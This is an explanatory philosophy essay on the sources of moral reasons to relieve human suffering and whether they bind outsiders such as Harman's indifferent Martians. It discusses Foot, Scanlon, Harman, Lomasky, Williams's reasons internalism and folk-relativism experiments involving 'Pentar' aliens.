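# Where moral reasons to promote human well-being come from, and whether they bind beings outside the human community

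## Reasons, well-being and three ways of standing outside human life

Moral philosophers commonly assume that a human being's suffering gives anyone who could relieve it some reason to do so. Suppose a car door has shut on a man's hand, he is in severe pain, and a passing stranger could free him by lifting the handle. The stranger will get no reward and nobody else is watching. Nearly everyone would agree that the stranger has a reason to open the door, and that the man's pain is that reason. It is much harder to explain why the pain is a reason for the stranger, who does not feel it.

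Some philosophers trace the stranger's reason to help to something he shares with the man, such as a common morality in which people expect help from one another, or an agreement from which both gain. Some trace it to the stranger's psychology, especially his desires or his sympathy. Others think that helping belongs to a good human life, or that anyone who acts for reasons at all must accept this one. Still others hold that the pain is bad for the man and that this is enough to give any passer-by a reason to help. An ordinary passer-by has the shared practices, the sympathy, the human nature and the power of reasoning, so in everyday life it makes little difference which of these answers is right. They lead to different conclusions about a passer-by who lacks something that human beings typically have.

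### What a reason is

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an agent's doing something, whether or not it motivates the agent. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in The New York Review of Books, gives the example of a driver whose car will hit a pedestrian unless he turns the wheel. That fact is a reason to turn the wheel even if he does not. A motivating reason is a consideration an agent acts on. The same consideration can be both, but it need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Her motivating reason is the benefit to the company, which does not count in favour of the tax. If the tax would reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason to introduce it, even though it does not motivate her.

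A normative reason need not settle what to do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought to keep quiet, even though there was still a reason to tell the joke. Philosophers call such a reason pro tanto, "to that extent". If the stranger at the car were running to pull a child out of a river, he might rightly run on, but the man's pain would still be a reason to stop. In the original example, helping requires almost nothing of the stranger, so the only question is whether he has any reason to help at all.

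T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, treats "is a reason for" as a relation with four places. Russell, in a review of Scanlon's *Being Realistic About Reasons*, writes it as R(p, x, c, a), meaning that the fact p is a reason for agent x in circumstances c to do a. In the car example, p is the fact that opening the door would end the man's pain, x is the stranger, a is lifting the handle, and c includes the stranger being within reach of it. The relation includes circumstances because the same fact may favour an act in one setting and not in another. For example, the fact that a phone call would please a friend is normally a reason to make it, but perhaps not if the friend would be taking pleasure in someone's misfortune.

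The dispute over the source of the reason is a dispute about x. Scanlon distinguishes general claims about reasons, which he calls pure, from claims about what a particular person has reason to do, which also depend on the facts of that person's situation. Here are two general claims that would each give an ordinary stranger a reason to open the door:

- For every agent x, if x can end a human being's pain at little cost, then x has a reason to end it.
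- For every agent x, if x can end a human being's pain at little cost and x cares about human beings, then x has a reason to end it.

They disagree about a stranger who does not care. Other philosophers would replace caring with another condition, such as belonging to a community or being human. The source of a reason is whatever explains why a given fact is a reason for a given agent, so a theory of the source is in effect a theory of what belongs in the if-clause. Scanlon thinks that no one can define the relation without appealing to reasons. Others define it through desires, sound deliberation, or valuable ends. All of them can use the relation's four places to state their disagreement.

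Reasons also differ in whether stating them requires essential reference to the agent who has them. Suppose a woman has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. A companion entry in the encyclopedia, *Reasons for Action: Agent-Neutral vs. Agent-Relative*, gives two principles that could explain this reason. The first is that p has a reason to promote any act A that will make someone happy. This yields an agent-neutral reason, which can be stated without essential reference to the agent, so anyone placed to act on it has it. The woman would then have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would be equally pleased. The second principle is that p has a reason to promote A if A will make p's friend happy. This yields an agent-relative reason, because it matters that the friend is hers.

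The man's pain could give a reason of either kind. "Someone is in pain" refers to no agent, while "one of my own people is in pain" refers to the agent who has the reason. A visitor from elsewhere could not have the second reason to help this man, however well it treated its own people. According to the entry, the distinction applies to basic principles about what to do, not to theories of what makes those principles hold. A philosopher who traces all reasons to what agents would want if fully informed could still conclude that there is an agent-neutral reason to relieve pain, provided that every fully informed agent would want pain relieved.

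### What well-being is

Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The words "for the one who lives it" distinguish well-being from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Likewise, a gift to charity may be morally good whether or not giving was good for the giver.

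There are three standard theories of well-being. According to hedonism, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", a device that would give people any experiences they liked. Many people say they would refuse to spend their lives plugged into it, because they want to do things and not merely seem to do them. According to desire theories, well-being is the fulfilment of a person's desires, often limited to those the person would still have if fully informed. According to objective list theories, it includes goods such as knowledge or friendship that do not consist merely in pleasure or in getting what one wants.

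For the man at the car, the choice between theories of well-being hardly matters. His pain is bad for him according to hedonism, it frustrates his very strong desire that it stop, and a list of goods and evils would be strange if it left out agony. The choice matters more for promoting well-being in general than for relieving pain, because the theories differ on what well-being consists of.

Some objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people because they perfect human nature. This is a claim about the person who benefits, and it does not imply that a helper must also be human to have a reason to help. A vet, for example, can have a reason to help an animal whose nature she does not share. No theory of well-being settles by itself what anyone should do about it, so the step from "good for someone" to "a reason for everyone" needs a separate argument.

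### Rules that apply and rules that give reasons

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot explained why the wrongness of leaving the man in pain does not by itself show that the stranger has a reason not to leave him.

Suppose someone tells a traveller that he should take a certain train, believing that the traveller is going home. If the adviser learns that the traveller is going somewhere else, he has to withdraw the "should". But nobody withdraws the moral judgement that a man should help on learning that helping serves none of his interests or desires. Immanuel Kant called a requirement that depends on the agent's ends a hypothetical imperative, and one that holds regardless of them a categorical imperative. By the time Foot wrote, even philosophers who rejected most of Kant's ethics considered it settled that moral requirements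 are categorical.

Foot replied that etiquette passes the same test. Its rules require a third-person answer to a third-person invitation, and they apply even to a guest who thinks they are nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not say "Sorry, I was mistaken" on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation in the club. Yet few people think that etiquette by itself gives the indifferent guest a reason to write in the third person. If he breaks the rule, others may call him rude, but he may still have had no reason to keep it. A rule can therefore apply to someone regardless of what he wants, yet give him no reason to follow it if he doesn't care about it.

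Foot went further and argued that morality has no better claim than etiquette to be categorical in the stronger, reason-giving sense. A man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, because Foot counted an action as irrational only if it in some way defeats the agent's own purposes. Talk of morality's "binding force" may reflect only the feelings that strict moral teaching leaves behind, much as people can feel that they are falling without believing that they are moving downward. The etiquette example does not prove these claims, but it puts the burden of explanation on those who think that morality gives everyone reasons, and they may be able to meet it.

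*Foot-Notes*, a 1971 reply to an earlier version of Foot's paper, argued that the moral "should" differs from the "should" in the rule about invitations. If that rule had no connection with anyone's desires or interests, it would be silly to offer it as a reason for acting, whereas a moral "should" can be supported by the nature of the action. There does seem to be a difference. But Foot could grant it and repeat her question, because we can know what makes an action wrong without yet knowing why its wrongness gives a particular agent a reason not to do it.

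Voorhoeve (2009), introducing an interview with Foot in *The Grammar of Goodness*, traces three successive positions she took. Foot first held that everyone has reason to cultivate courage, temperance and wisdom, because these are advantageous whatever one's desires. In 1972 she compared morality with etiquette. In her last book, *Natural Goodness*, she argued that acting on moral reasons is simply part of practical rationality. The distinction between applying to someone and giving him a reason still matters for this last position, because Foot is trying to show that moral requirements do both.

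### Bound, moved, blamed

In this report, a demand binds a being when that being has a normative reason to comply with it. People can judge a being by a demand that does not bind it, as the club judges its departing member. A visitor from another planet who walked past the car might be callous by every human standard, but this alone would not show that it had any reason to stop.

Being bound by a reason is different from being motivated by it. A stranger who feels nothing at the sight of the trapped hand is like Nagel's driver who does not turn the wheel. His failure to respond does not by itself show that he had no reason to respond. Some philosophers argue that an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing motivations could lead him to do it, but this claim about where reasons come from needs defending.

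A person may have a reason not to do something and still not be to blame for doing it. In an example of Judith Thomson's, someone comes home and flips a light switch, and by an extraordinary coincidence this causes a small lightning flash next door that badly burns the neighbour. The coming injury seems to count strongly against flipping the switch, but no one could have foreseen it, so it would be unfair to blame the person who did it. Perspectivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, reply that a fact bears on what people ought to do only if it lies within their epistemic perspective, for instance if they know it or are in a position to know it. To avoid this dispute, we can assume that whoever walks past the car knows that the man is in pain and that lifting the handle will free him.

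What outsiders owe us is also a different question from what we owe them. A newborn baby cannot act on reasons, so no demand binds it, yet adults have strong reasons to keep it warm. Conversely, a being that reasons well might have reasons to help human beings even if nothing could go well or badly for it, which would leave them no well-being to promote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that one account of well-being fits every individual whose life can go well or badly, including non-human animals, though some philosophers want a separate account for non-humans. On either view, a visitor's suffering could matter even if human suffering gave the visitor no reason to act.

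Owing something to someone also goes beyond having a reason to do it. A directed duty is a duty that one being owes to another in particular, and breaking it wrongs that other being. The passer-by might have a reason to open the door without owing it to the man. The man could then wish that the passer-by had stopped, but could not complain of being wronged.

### Four test beings

An outsider is a being that can act on reasons but lacks at least one of human community, human psychology and human nature. Community here means living among people who share practices and have expectations of one another. Psychology means the feelings typical of human beings, above all sympathy. Nature means being a living thing of the human kind, whatever one's upbringing or feelings.

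| Being | Human community | Human psychology | Human nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human raised in isolation | No | Yes | Yes |
| A human without empathy who lives in society | Yes | Lacks empathy | Yes |
| A visitor of another species who feels sympathy for humans | No | Has sympathy | No |
| A visitor who lacks all three | No | No | No |

These cases are idealised. No infant survives without care, and a child nobody ever spoke to would probably grow up with damaged feelings as well as without a community. The isolated human in the table nevertheless has an intact capacity for sympathy. The human without empathy knows the rules of his society and can follow them when it suits him. He could easily be the "amoral man" of Foot's paper, who agrees that an act is immoral but ignores the fact, although Foot does not say what that man feels.

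The last visitor makes plans, weighs evidence and understands well enough what pain is, but it does not care about ours, much like the Martians in an argument by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman. It differs from the sympathetic visitor only in its feelings, so if one of the two has a reason to lift the handle and the other has none, the difference must come from feeling. The isolated human and the sympathetic visitor both have sympathy but no community, so any difference in their reasons would have to come from human nature.

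We have to test each proposed foundation by imagining each of the four in turn beside the car. If a foundation gives one of them no reason to open the door, that alone does not refute it, because the last visitor may really have no such reason.

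## Harman's visitors who do not care about human beings

Gilbert Harman described beings much like the last visitor in the table and argued that it would not be true that they ought to spare us. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish translation of a paper he published in 1975, Harman (2015) imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and have no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would injure one of us does not by itself give them any reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would fight back and see them as terrible enemies to drive off or even destroy, but we would not think that they ought to act differently.

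His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A being ought morally to refrain from harming people only if it has a reason to refrain.
2. A being has such a reason only if its own ends or commitments supply one.
3. The visitors' ends and commitments supply none.
4. So it is not true that the visitors ought morally to refrain from harming people.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the visitors ought to refrain must reject at least one of them. Whether premise 3 is true depends mostly on the details of the story. It would be false if the visitors wanted to trade with us or feared our weapons, because attacking us would then interfere with something they wanted. In a later version of the example, Harman makes the visitors invulnerable, which at least rules out fear of our weapons.

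The argument depends heavily on premise 2, which Harman assumes in the 1975 paper. He mentions the Kantian view that reason alone could be a source of motivation, says that he will assume it is mistaken, and puts off a full discussion. Premise 2 needs its own defence, but we can examine premise 1 separately.

Foot would have rejected premise 1 in 1972, because she did not think that a moral "should" stops applying to someone who has no reason to obey it. Harman thinks that we do withdraw "ought" when we learn that moral considerations cannot motivate someone, though we still condemn them. Both agree that an indifferent being may have no reason to help or spare anyone, but they disagree about whether we can still say that it ought to.

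### Inner judgments

Harman limits his claim to what he calls inner judgments. These are judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it. According to Harman, we make them only about people we think the relevant moral considerations could motivate. Calling someone a traitor or an enemy, or calling an institution unjust, is not an inner judgment.

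One of Harman's examples is a human being, a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated who has learned since childhood to honour the members of the "family" and despise everyone else. His employers send him to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt. If we told him that he ought not to do it, he would laugh, and we would give him no reason to stop unless we mentioned some practical difficulty, such as the risk of getting caught. Harman concludes that it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, though we can still call him a criminal and hope that the police find him. The argument therefore does not depend on the visitors' coming from another planet. The employee is human, and premise 3 would be false of a visitor who felt sympathy for us, because that visitor would have ends that count against hurting us.

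Harman distinguishes the moral "ought" of inner judgments, which connects an agent with an act, from three other uses of the word. Detectives waiting at the bank may say that the killer ought to be there soon, meaning only that they expect him. Someone thinking about the killer's plan may say that he ought to go in by the back door, meaning that this would be the more rational way to do it. And anyone may say that gangsters ought not to go around killing people, meaning that it is terrible that this happens. This last "ought" assesses a state of affairs. Harman similarly holds that we can say the killer's action was wrong, but not that it was wrong of him to do it.

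Harman can agree with a horrified onlooker that what the visitors do is terrible and wrong, and that it ought never to happen. He refuses only to say that they ought not to do it. This makes his conclusion easier to accept but hard to check against ordinary reactions, because someone who protests that the visitors surely ought not to kill us may be using "ought" in a sense that Harman allows.

Harman also appeals to a reaction that many people may share. He says it sounds too weak to remark that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, and that we would rather say Hitler was evil. Harman denies that the scale of the crime explains this, and he compares Hitler with Stalin. Someone might believe that Stalin foresaw millions of deaths, dreaded them, and went ahead in anguish because he thought the alternative would be even worse. This person could still say, without sounding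 strange, that it was wrong of Stalin. According to Harman, the difference is that we imagine this Stalin as someone whom moral considerations could have moved.

Harman gives the moral "ought" a logical form with four places, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, D is the course of action that the best reasons support for A. Scanlon's relation R(p, x, c, a) also has four places, but it has no separate place for what the agent wants or intends. For Harman, a claim about what the visitors ought to do is incomplete until we know which attitudes are meant, much as "That dog is big" is incomplete until we know whether the comparison is with chihuahuas or with dogs in general. Normally the speaker, agent and audience share these attitudes, which Harman traces to a tacit agreement among them, but the visitors share no such attitudes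 with us.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) argues that a moral demand applies to a person only if he accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance of nonmoral facts, a failure to think something through, or a nonmoral mental defect such as irrationality or mental illness. To accept a demand is to intend to act on it. So the demand not to hurt people could apply to a visitor that hurt them only because it did not know that they feel pain.

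The human without empathy is a harder case. If he intends to keep the rule against hurting people, it applies to him even though he feels nothing for them. If he rejects the rule, it could still apply to him, provided that his lack of empathy is a mental illness and he would accept the rule if he were well. But a visitor whose whole species lacks empathy is not ill. Harman's condition could thus treat two equally indifferent beings differently because one of them is a defective member of its kind, which is surprising for a theory based on each agent's own commitments.

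Another objection is that the view may be incoherent. If a demand applies to us but not to the visitors, something has to explain the difference, and the explanation seems to be a more general moral principle that covers both groups. Harman replies that the general principle need not be a moral one. Given what each group already accepts, it may be rational for us to accept the demand but not for them, and then the only demand on both is to be rational. As he openly accepts, this means he cannot hold that whatever would be wrong of him would be wrong of anyone else in a similar situation.

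### Is the judgment mistaken, or only pointless?

In the 1975 paper, Harman supports premise 1 mainly by pointing out that certain sentences sound odd. Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, agrees that it is odd to remonstrate with the killer from Murder, Incorporated, but thinks this is only because it would do no good.

Lomasky contrasts the killer with a car and with a man who has brain damage. It would be senseless to tell a station wagon that it ought not to have run over a pedestrian. It would also be confused to insist that the man was wrong to stroke a frightened child's hair if he could neither understand the criticism nor respond to it. The killer understands what we ask of him and rejects it. If someone told him that he ought to kill Ortcutt and get it over with, he would agree, and the remark might even spur him on. Lomasky argues that if it makes sense to tell the killer that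 he ought to kill Ortcutt, it must also make sense to tell him that he ought not to.

Harman could answer that the first remark makes sense because the killer's own commitments support it, while nothing the killer cares about supports the second. Lomasky anticipates such a reply and objects that it uses Harman's theory to explain away evidence against the theory.

Another of Lomasky's examples is more difficult for Harman. Suppose a friend is distraught at the thought of the murder, but also believes that people must keep their promises and knows that the killer has promised to do the job. Our friend respects our moral judgment. If we tell him that the killer ought not to do it, he can understand us and may change his mind. The killer is still indifferent, yet the sentence no longer sounds odd. Harman might suggest that we are only saying how terrible the murder would be, but our friend already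 knows that and is wondering what the killer should do.

Similarly, while the visitors are destroying a city, we might well say to one another that they ought not to be doing this, even if there were no point in saying it to them. Lomasky's objection shows only that Harman cannot establish premise 1 by pointing out how odd it is to tell an indifferent being what it ought to do. It does not show that the visitors have a reason to stop.

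### The classroom exchanges

Harman later tried the example on his students. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, a reply to Riva and Stich, he proposes it as a test of whether someone is intuitively a moral relativist. A moral absolutist, in his sense, thinks that the same moral demands apply to everybody and that everybody has strong reasons to meet them. A relativist denies this. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* had objected to one of his formulations, about how to assign truth conditions to moral judgments, because Harman had not explained this practice well enough for anyone to tell whether a naive subject agreed with him. The Martian example avoids this problem because people can answer it without knowing what a truth condition is.

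Harman describes three exchanges that all begin with the same question about Martians who land on Earth. No human weapon can hurt them, they do not care about human beings at all, and they have no reason to refrain from harming people. Might it still be true that they morally ought to refrain, and would it be wrong of them to harm people?

The first student says that it would not be wrong for the Martians to harm people. The second says that it would be wrong, and that the Martians have a moral reason not to do it. When Harman reminds this student that the Martians are supposed to have no reason whatsoever, the student takes back the claim about the reason. Harman then asks whether it can be wrong of them to harm people if they have no reason not to, and the student guesses that it can't. The third student begins like the second, but answers the reminder by saying that she thought Harman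 meant no reason of self-interest, and that she does not see how the Martians could have no moral reason to refrain. Harman thinks that the first exchange strongly suggests that the student is a relativist, and that the third strongly suggests that the student is not. He is inclined to think that only relativists could take part in the second.

Harman asks his students to suppose both that the Martians do not care about us and that they have no reason to spare us. The first claim is about the Martians' psychology and the second is about what counts in favour of what, so the second follows from the first only with the help of premise 2. The third student grants that the Martians are indifferent but refuses to suppose that they have no reason to spare us. To her, Harman's request is much like being asked to imagine a man in agony to whom nothing bad is happening. If human suffering is a reason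 for anyone who could cause or prevent it, indifference cannot remove that reason, and Harman has asked her to suppose something impossible.

She and Harman both accept premise 1. He starts from the claim that the Martians have no reason not to harm us and concludes that it would not be wrong of them to do so, while she starts from the claim that it would be wrong and concludes that they must have a reason not to. We cannot tell from premise 1 which of them has the right starting point.

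The second student's change of mind is weaker evidence of relativism than Harman takes it to be. A professor corrects the student and then asks a leading question, and people often accept a supposition for the sake of argument without believing it could be true. Harman also does not say how many students gave each reply.

Some philosophers answer that it would be wrong for the Martians to harm us even though they have no reason to refrain. None of the students gives this answer. Harman had no use for it, because he built the test on the assumption that anyone subject to a moral demand has a reason to comply with it.

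### Acting wrongly without a reason not to

Moral rationalism is the view that if an act is morally wrong for an agent, that agent has a reason not to do it. Premise 1 is the corresponding claim that if an agent morally ought to do something, he has a reason to do it. In the 1978 paper, Harman supports this premise by contrasting morality with law. A legal demand applies to everyone in a certain area who meets certain conditions, whether or not they have a compelling reason to obey. If a law carried no penalty and nobody had a moral reason to observe it, we might still say that residents had a legal obligation to comply. But Harman thinks we would not say that they legally ought to, because "ought" is a word for speaking about reasons. If morality requires something of a person, however, he ought to do it, and so he has a reason to do it.

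Someone could agree with Harman that "ought" always implies a reason and still doubt the last step, which needs an argument that people ought, in this sense, to do whatever morality requires of them. Foot's comparison with etiquette was meant to cast doubt on that claim.

Rationalists can also argue from blame. Suppose someone tells the stranger in our first example, "It was wrong of you to leave the man with his hand in the door, although you had no reason to open it." Adding that he had no reason seems to withdraw the criticism. When we blame a person for an act, we seem to assume that he had a reason against it that he should have heeded. The rationalist claims that nobody is to blame for an act he had no reason to avoid, which is compatible with Thomson's light switch case, where someone had such a reason but was not to blame.

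This argument is convincing about ordinary people, whom we expect to answer for what they do, but less so about the visitors. We might think that the visitors act wrongly without blaming them, and then the argument would show only that blameworthy wrongdoing requires a reason.

Harman connects reasons with motivation. He thinks that saying a person has a conclusive reason to do something means that the person could decide to do it through sound practical reasoning. He considers an objection from the American philosopher William Frankena, who distinguishes two senses of "reason". A motivating reason is one that could lead the agent to act, and it may depend on such reasoning. A justifying reason is a reason to think that one ought to do something, and it need not depend on the agent's motives.

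Harman replies that Frankena has given no evidence that the word "reason" is ambiguous, and that his definition of a justifying reason is circular. Suppose that thinking one ought to do something is thinking one has reasons to do it, and that these are reasons to think one ought to do it. Then a person who thinks he ought to help thinks only that he has reason to think he ought to help. This objection counts against Frankena's definition, but not against the simpler idea that a normative reason is a fact that favours an act. Even if Frankena is right, premise 1 is unaffected, because he allows that a person who is subject to a moral demand has a reason of some kind. He rejects premise 2, so the third student could side with him.

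David Brink and Peter Railton, two American philosophers who believe that there are moral facts, reject premise 1. Railton holds, roughly, that an act is right if it would be rational from a standpoint that counts the interests of everyone affected equally. Whether an attack on human beings would be right therefore depends on how it would affect everyone, regardless of whether the attackers care about us. Whether the attackers have a reason to care if it is right depends instead on their own ends. So an attack could be wrong even though the visitors have no reason to call it off. Brink points out that we seem able to imagine an amoralist, who knows that something is wrong and asks what reason he has not to do it.

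Everyone in this dispute has to give up something that seems plausible about the visitors. Harman gives up the claim that it would be wrong of them to kill us, which many people will find hard to accept. The third student keeps that claim, but she has to say that the visitors have a reason not to kill us that does not depend on anything they want or intend, and she has to explain where that reason comes from. Brink and Railton can say that the visitors act wrongly even if they have no reason not to, but they have to give up the idea that an act's wrongness always gives the one deciding whether to do it a reason not to.

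Brink and Railton allow that a demand can condemn the visitors without binding them. This may be the right verdict, and it is closer than Harman's to what most of us would say. But rejecting premise 1 doesn't show that the visitors have any reason to spare anyone. To show that a being has a reason to take human suffering into account even if it doesn't care about it, one has to reject premise 2.

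### What people say about the Pentars

Philosophers on many sides have assumed that ordinary people believe in objective moral truth, and some early experiments seemed to confirm this. Shaun Nichols asked participants about two people who disagree over whether it is okay to hit others just because you feel like it, and about 78% said that one was right and the other wrong. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) suggested that such results depend on whom the participants have in mind. In the same way, Americans may say that anyone who denies that January is a winter month is mistaken, but change their answer when they think of Australians.

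In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two violent acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds him extremely unattractive, and Dylan stabs a random passer-by to test a new knife. The students were told that a classmate thought the act was wrong and a second judge thought it was permissible. For some students the second judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture. For a third group it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar, so students in the Pentar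 group leaned toward saying that both judges could be right.

The researchers repeated the study with 151 students at the National University of Singapore and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Who the judge was accounted for about 4% of the variation in the answers, compared with 16% in New York, and the result was barely statistically significant.

Their later studies tested other explanations of the pattern. When 61 students in Charleston each considered all three judges, they still gave different answers, so they apparently did not regard the difference as a bias to correct. Another experiment, with 88 students at Duke University, showed that the students were not relativists about everything. When a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about a factual question, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, the students tended to think that someone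 must be wrong (an average of 5.5). They tended not to think so when the two disagreed about robbing the Red Cross or breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital (3.3).

In the last study, 90 students rated their agreement with either the statement that one of the beliefs must be incorrect or the statement that one of the judges must lack good reason for his belief. In the moral cases, they mostly rejected the first statement (average 2.9) and leaned slightly towards the second (average 4.4). They seem to have distinguished whether a belief is true from whether it is well supported. However, the study covered only reasons for holding a belief, not reasons for acting.

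Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that many participants had thought the exotic judges misunderstood the act. A Mamilon might, for example, think the stabbing was part of a ritual or that the victim had consented. Two people with different acts in mind can both be correct. Sousa and colleagues repeated the original design with American adults recruited online, analyzed data from 610 of them, and found the same decline from a somewhat higher starting point.

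| Average agreement that at least one judge must be wrong | Fellow student | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 223 students in New York | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 61 students who considered all three | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sousa and colleagues, 610 adults | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

This time the researchers also asked whether participants had assumed that the judge understood the victims' aversion to being killed or stabbed. Agreement fell from 5.7 for the fellow student to 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. Participants who credited the judge with this understanding were more likely to say that someone must be wrong. The judge's identity still made a difference after the researchers allowed for these assumptions, so the judge's presumed misunderstanding was not the whole explanation.

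In a second study, with 244 participants, Sousa and colleagues made the descriptions more explicit. The student now stabbed an innocent person against that person's will, and the father killed a healthy child. Participants could say that only the judge who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter. Clear majorities said that only the condemning judge was correct when the other judge was an American or a Mamilon, and the small difference between these two groups could have been due to chance. When the other judge was a Pentar, only about half gave that answer. This may be partly because the Pentars were described as feeling neither pleasure nor pain, so participants might wonder whether such a being knows what a stabbing is like. In a third study, the researchers varied how well the alien could understand the act, and they report high rates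 of objectivist answers. This is relevant to our last visitor, which fully understands pain but does not care about ours.

Beebe (2021) raises a different objection in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, and it also applies to the early experiments. A relativist who believes that each culture's values determine what is wrong in that culture would also say that one of two disagreeing classmates must be mistaken, because they share a culture. Likewise, if two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on, one of them is mistaken, although nobody thinks that driving on the right is an objective moral requirement. So a participant who says that someone must be mistaken has not expressed a belief in objective moral truth. According to Beebe, the question measures only whether people think the two judgments can both be true.

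Beebe still thinks the results are informative. He reports that Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe replicated the pattern in 2018 and also asked participants whether the two people disagreed. When the two came from different cultures, participants were just as likely to say that they disagreed, but less likely to say that one of them must be wrong. Beebe's explanation is that "wrong", somewhat like "I", expresses different things when different people use it. Sousa and colleagues' findings weaken this explanation for the killing and stabbing cases, because some participants may have accepted that both people could be correct only because they thought the two were judging different acts.

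None of these experiments tests Harman's argument, because Horace and Dylan are human beings and the Pentar only has an opinion about what they did. Harman distinguishes two claims. The first is that conflicting judgments about the same case can both be right. The second is that different agents can be subject to different moral demands, with no deeper demand that explains the difference. He notes that a person could accept either claim and reject the other. The experiments are about the first claim, and his visitors are an example of the second. A participant might think that the Pentar's opinion of Dylan is plainly mistaken and also think, with Brink and Railton, that a Pentar would have no reason not to stab people itself.

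Sarkissian and colleagues came closest to asking about agents in their fourth study, in which 118 students read about either American or Algerian attackers. The attacker's nationality made no overall difference. But an Algerian student still belongs to the human community, and the participants were again rating the judges. To test premise 1, researchers would have to make the Pentar the attacker and ask participants whether the stabbing was wrong of the Pentar and whether the Pentar had any reason not to do it. They would also have to avoid Harman's mistake of telling participants beforehand that it had none.

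## Reasons that depend on the agent's own desires

Harman assumed that his visitors have a reason to spare us only if their own ends or commitments supply one. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued for a very similar claim in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). His view, called reasons internalism, is that an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from his existing motivations could lead him to do it. Motivational internalism is a different view, about what it takes to make a moral judgment sincerely, and a philosopher can hold either without the other.

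### Gin, petrol and Owen Wingrave

Williams holds that a person has a reason to do what would satisfy one of his desires, unless the desire rests on a false belief. Wrongly believing that an action would satisfy a desire does not give him a reason to do it. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. It would be very odd to say that he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, even though he thinks he does. If he drank it, we would explain his action just as we would if it had been gin, so someone interested only in explaining actions might say that he had a reason. Williams disagrees, because claims about reasons also concern what it would be rational for the agent to do. A person can also have a reason he does not know about, because he is ignorant of some fact that would move him.

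Williams also thinks that an agent's reasons can come from much more than desires in the ordinary sense. The agent's "subjective motivational set", or S, includes emotional reactions, personal loyalties, long-term projects and dispositions to judge things good or bad. Nothing in it has to be selfish. Deliberation is also more than finding the means to an end. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would be entertaining, and someone with two conflicting aims has to decide which matters more to him. Imagining an outcome in detail can create a desire for it or destroy one. Williams admits that there is no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he regards this vagueness as a merit of his theory.

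A stranger who hurries past the car thinking about his train may therefore have a reason to stop even though he feels no desire to. If he would want to help after looking properly at the man's face, sound deliberation could lead him from his existing motivations to lifting the handle.

Williams then asks whether anyone has a reason that he could not reach in this way. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his S would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. If his family know this and still say there is a reason for him to enlist, they are claiming that he has an external reason, one that does not depend on his motivations.

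Williams objects that a reason must be able to explain an action. If family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could act on it, and it would then help explain why he enlisted. But the truth of the family's claim could not explain this by itself, because the claim, if true, was already true when Owen had no inclination to join. His coming to believe the claim might explain it. Williams grants that this belief would probably motivate Owen, but if Owen believes that family honour is a reason for action, he already has a new disposition in his S, and so he now has an internal reason.

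The argument therefore depends on how Owen could come to believe that he has a reason to enlist. A moving speech by his grandfather might persuade him, but that would not be enough, because the family think he would be getting something right. For that, he must reach the new motivation by deliberating correctly. But deliberation has to start from a motivation he already has, and none of Owen's leads to the army. If one did, his reason to enlist would already have been internal. Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. He calls it "bluff" to concede that nothing in Owen's motivations supports enlisting and still suggest that he is irrational not to enlist.

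### Doubts about the argument

Stephen Finlay and Mark Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, set out a standard reading of this argument. On this reading, a fact is a reason for someone only if it could motivate them, and it could motivate them only if they have a desire it could appeal to. Finlay and Schroeder object that "could" seems to change meaning between the two premises. Most people would agree that the man's pain is a reason for the last visitor only if it could move the visitor in some sense, perhaps if the visitor were fully rational or virtuous. But a more virtuous visitor might have desires that the actual one lacks, so nothing follows about what the actual visitor wants. If "could" instead means "could, given the visitor's present psychology", the conclusion follows, but believers in external reasons deny the first premise so read.

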